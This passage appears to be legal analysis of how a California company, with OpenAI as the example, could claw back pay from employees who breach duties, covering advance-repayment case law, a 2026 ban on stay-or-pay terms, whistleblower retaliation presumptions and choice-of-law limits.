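Treating a cash bonus as an advance has some legal support. In *Steinhebel v. Los Angeles Times*, a 2005 case, a state appeals court let the newspaper reclaim commissions from sales staff when customers cancelled within 28 days. Extending that reasoning from 28 days to seven years would be a bold argument, especially if the employee had paid tax on the money and bought a house with it. Even if the argument succeeded, the company would be unwise to deduct the bonus from the employee's final pay cheque and would probably have to sue.

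The clause should also depend on the breach, never on the employee's departure, because since January 2026 California has banned most new contract terms that make workers repay an employer for leaving. If a company punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report of wrongdoing, the law presumes retaliation and the company has to rebut it. A board would therefore need very good records to dock an engineer's pay soon after she had spoken to the attorney general.

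The company would have to put a penalty clause in new awards, or offer staff something in return for their consent to add it to shares they already hold. OpenAI's purchase of $7 billion in staff shares would have been an obvious time to seek that consent, because sellers wanted something that only the company could give them. But making the sale conditional on a penalty clause would have reminded many of them of the exit papers of 2024, and a court might have questioned whether they consented freely.

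Executives are easier to bind to a clawback. Employees in California can usually void a contract term that applies another state's law, unless their own lawyer helped negotiate the contract. A vice-president with a lawyer could therefore agree to a clawback under the law of Delaware, where many companies are incorporated, while an on-call engineer who signed a standard form would keep California's protection.
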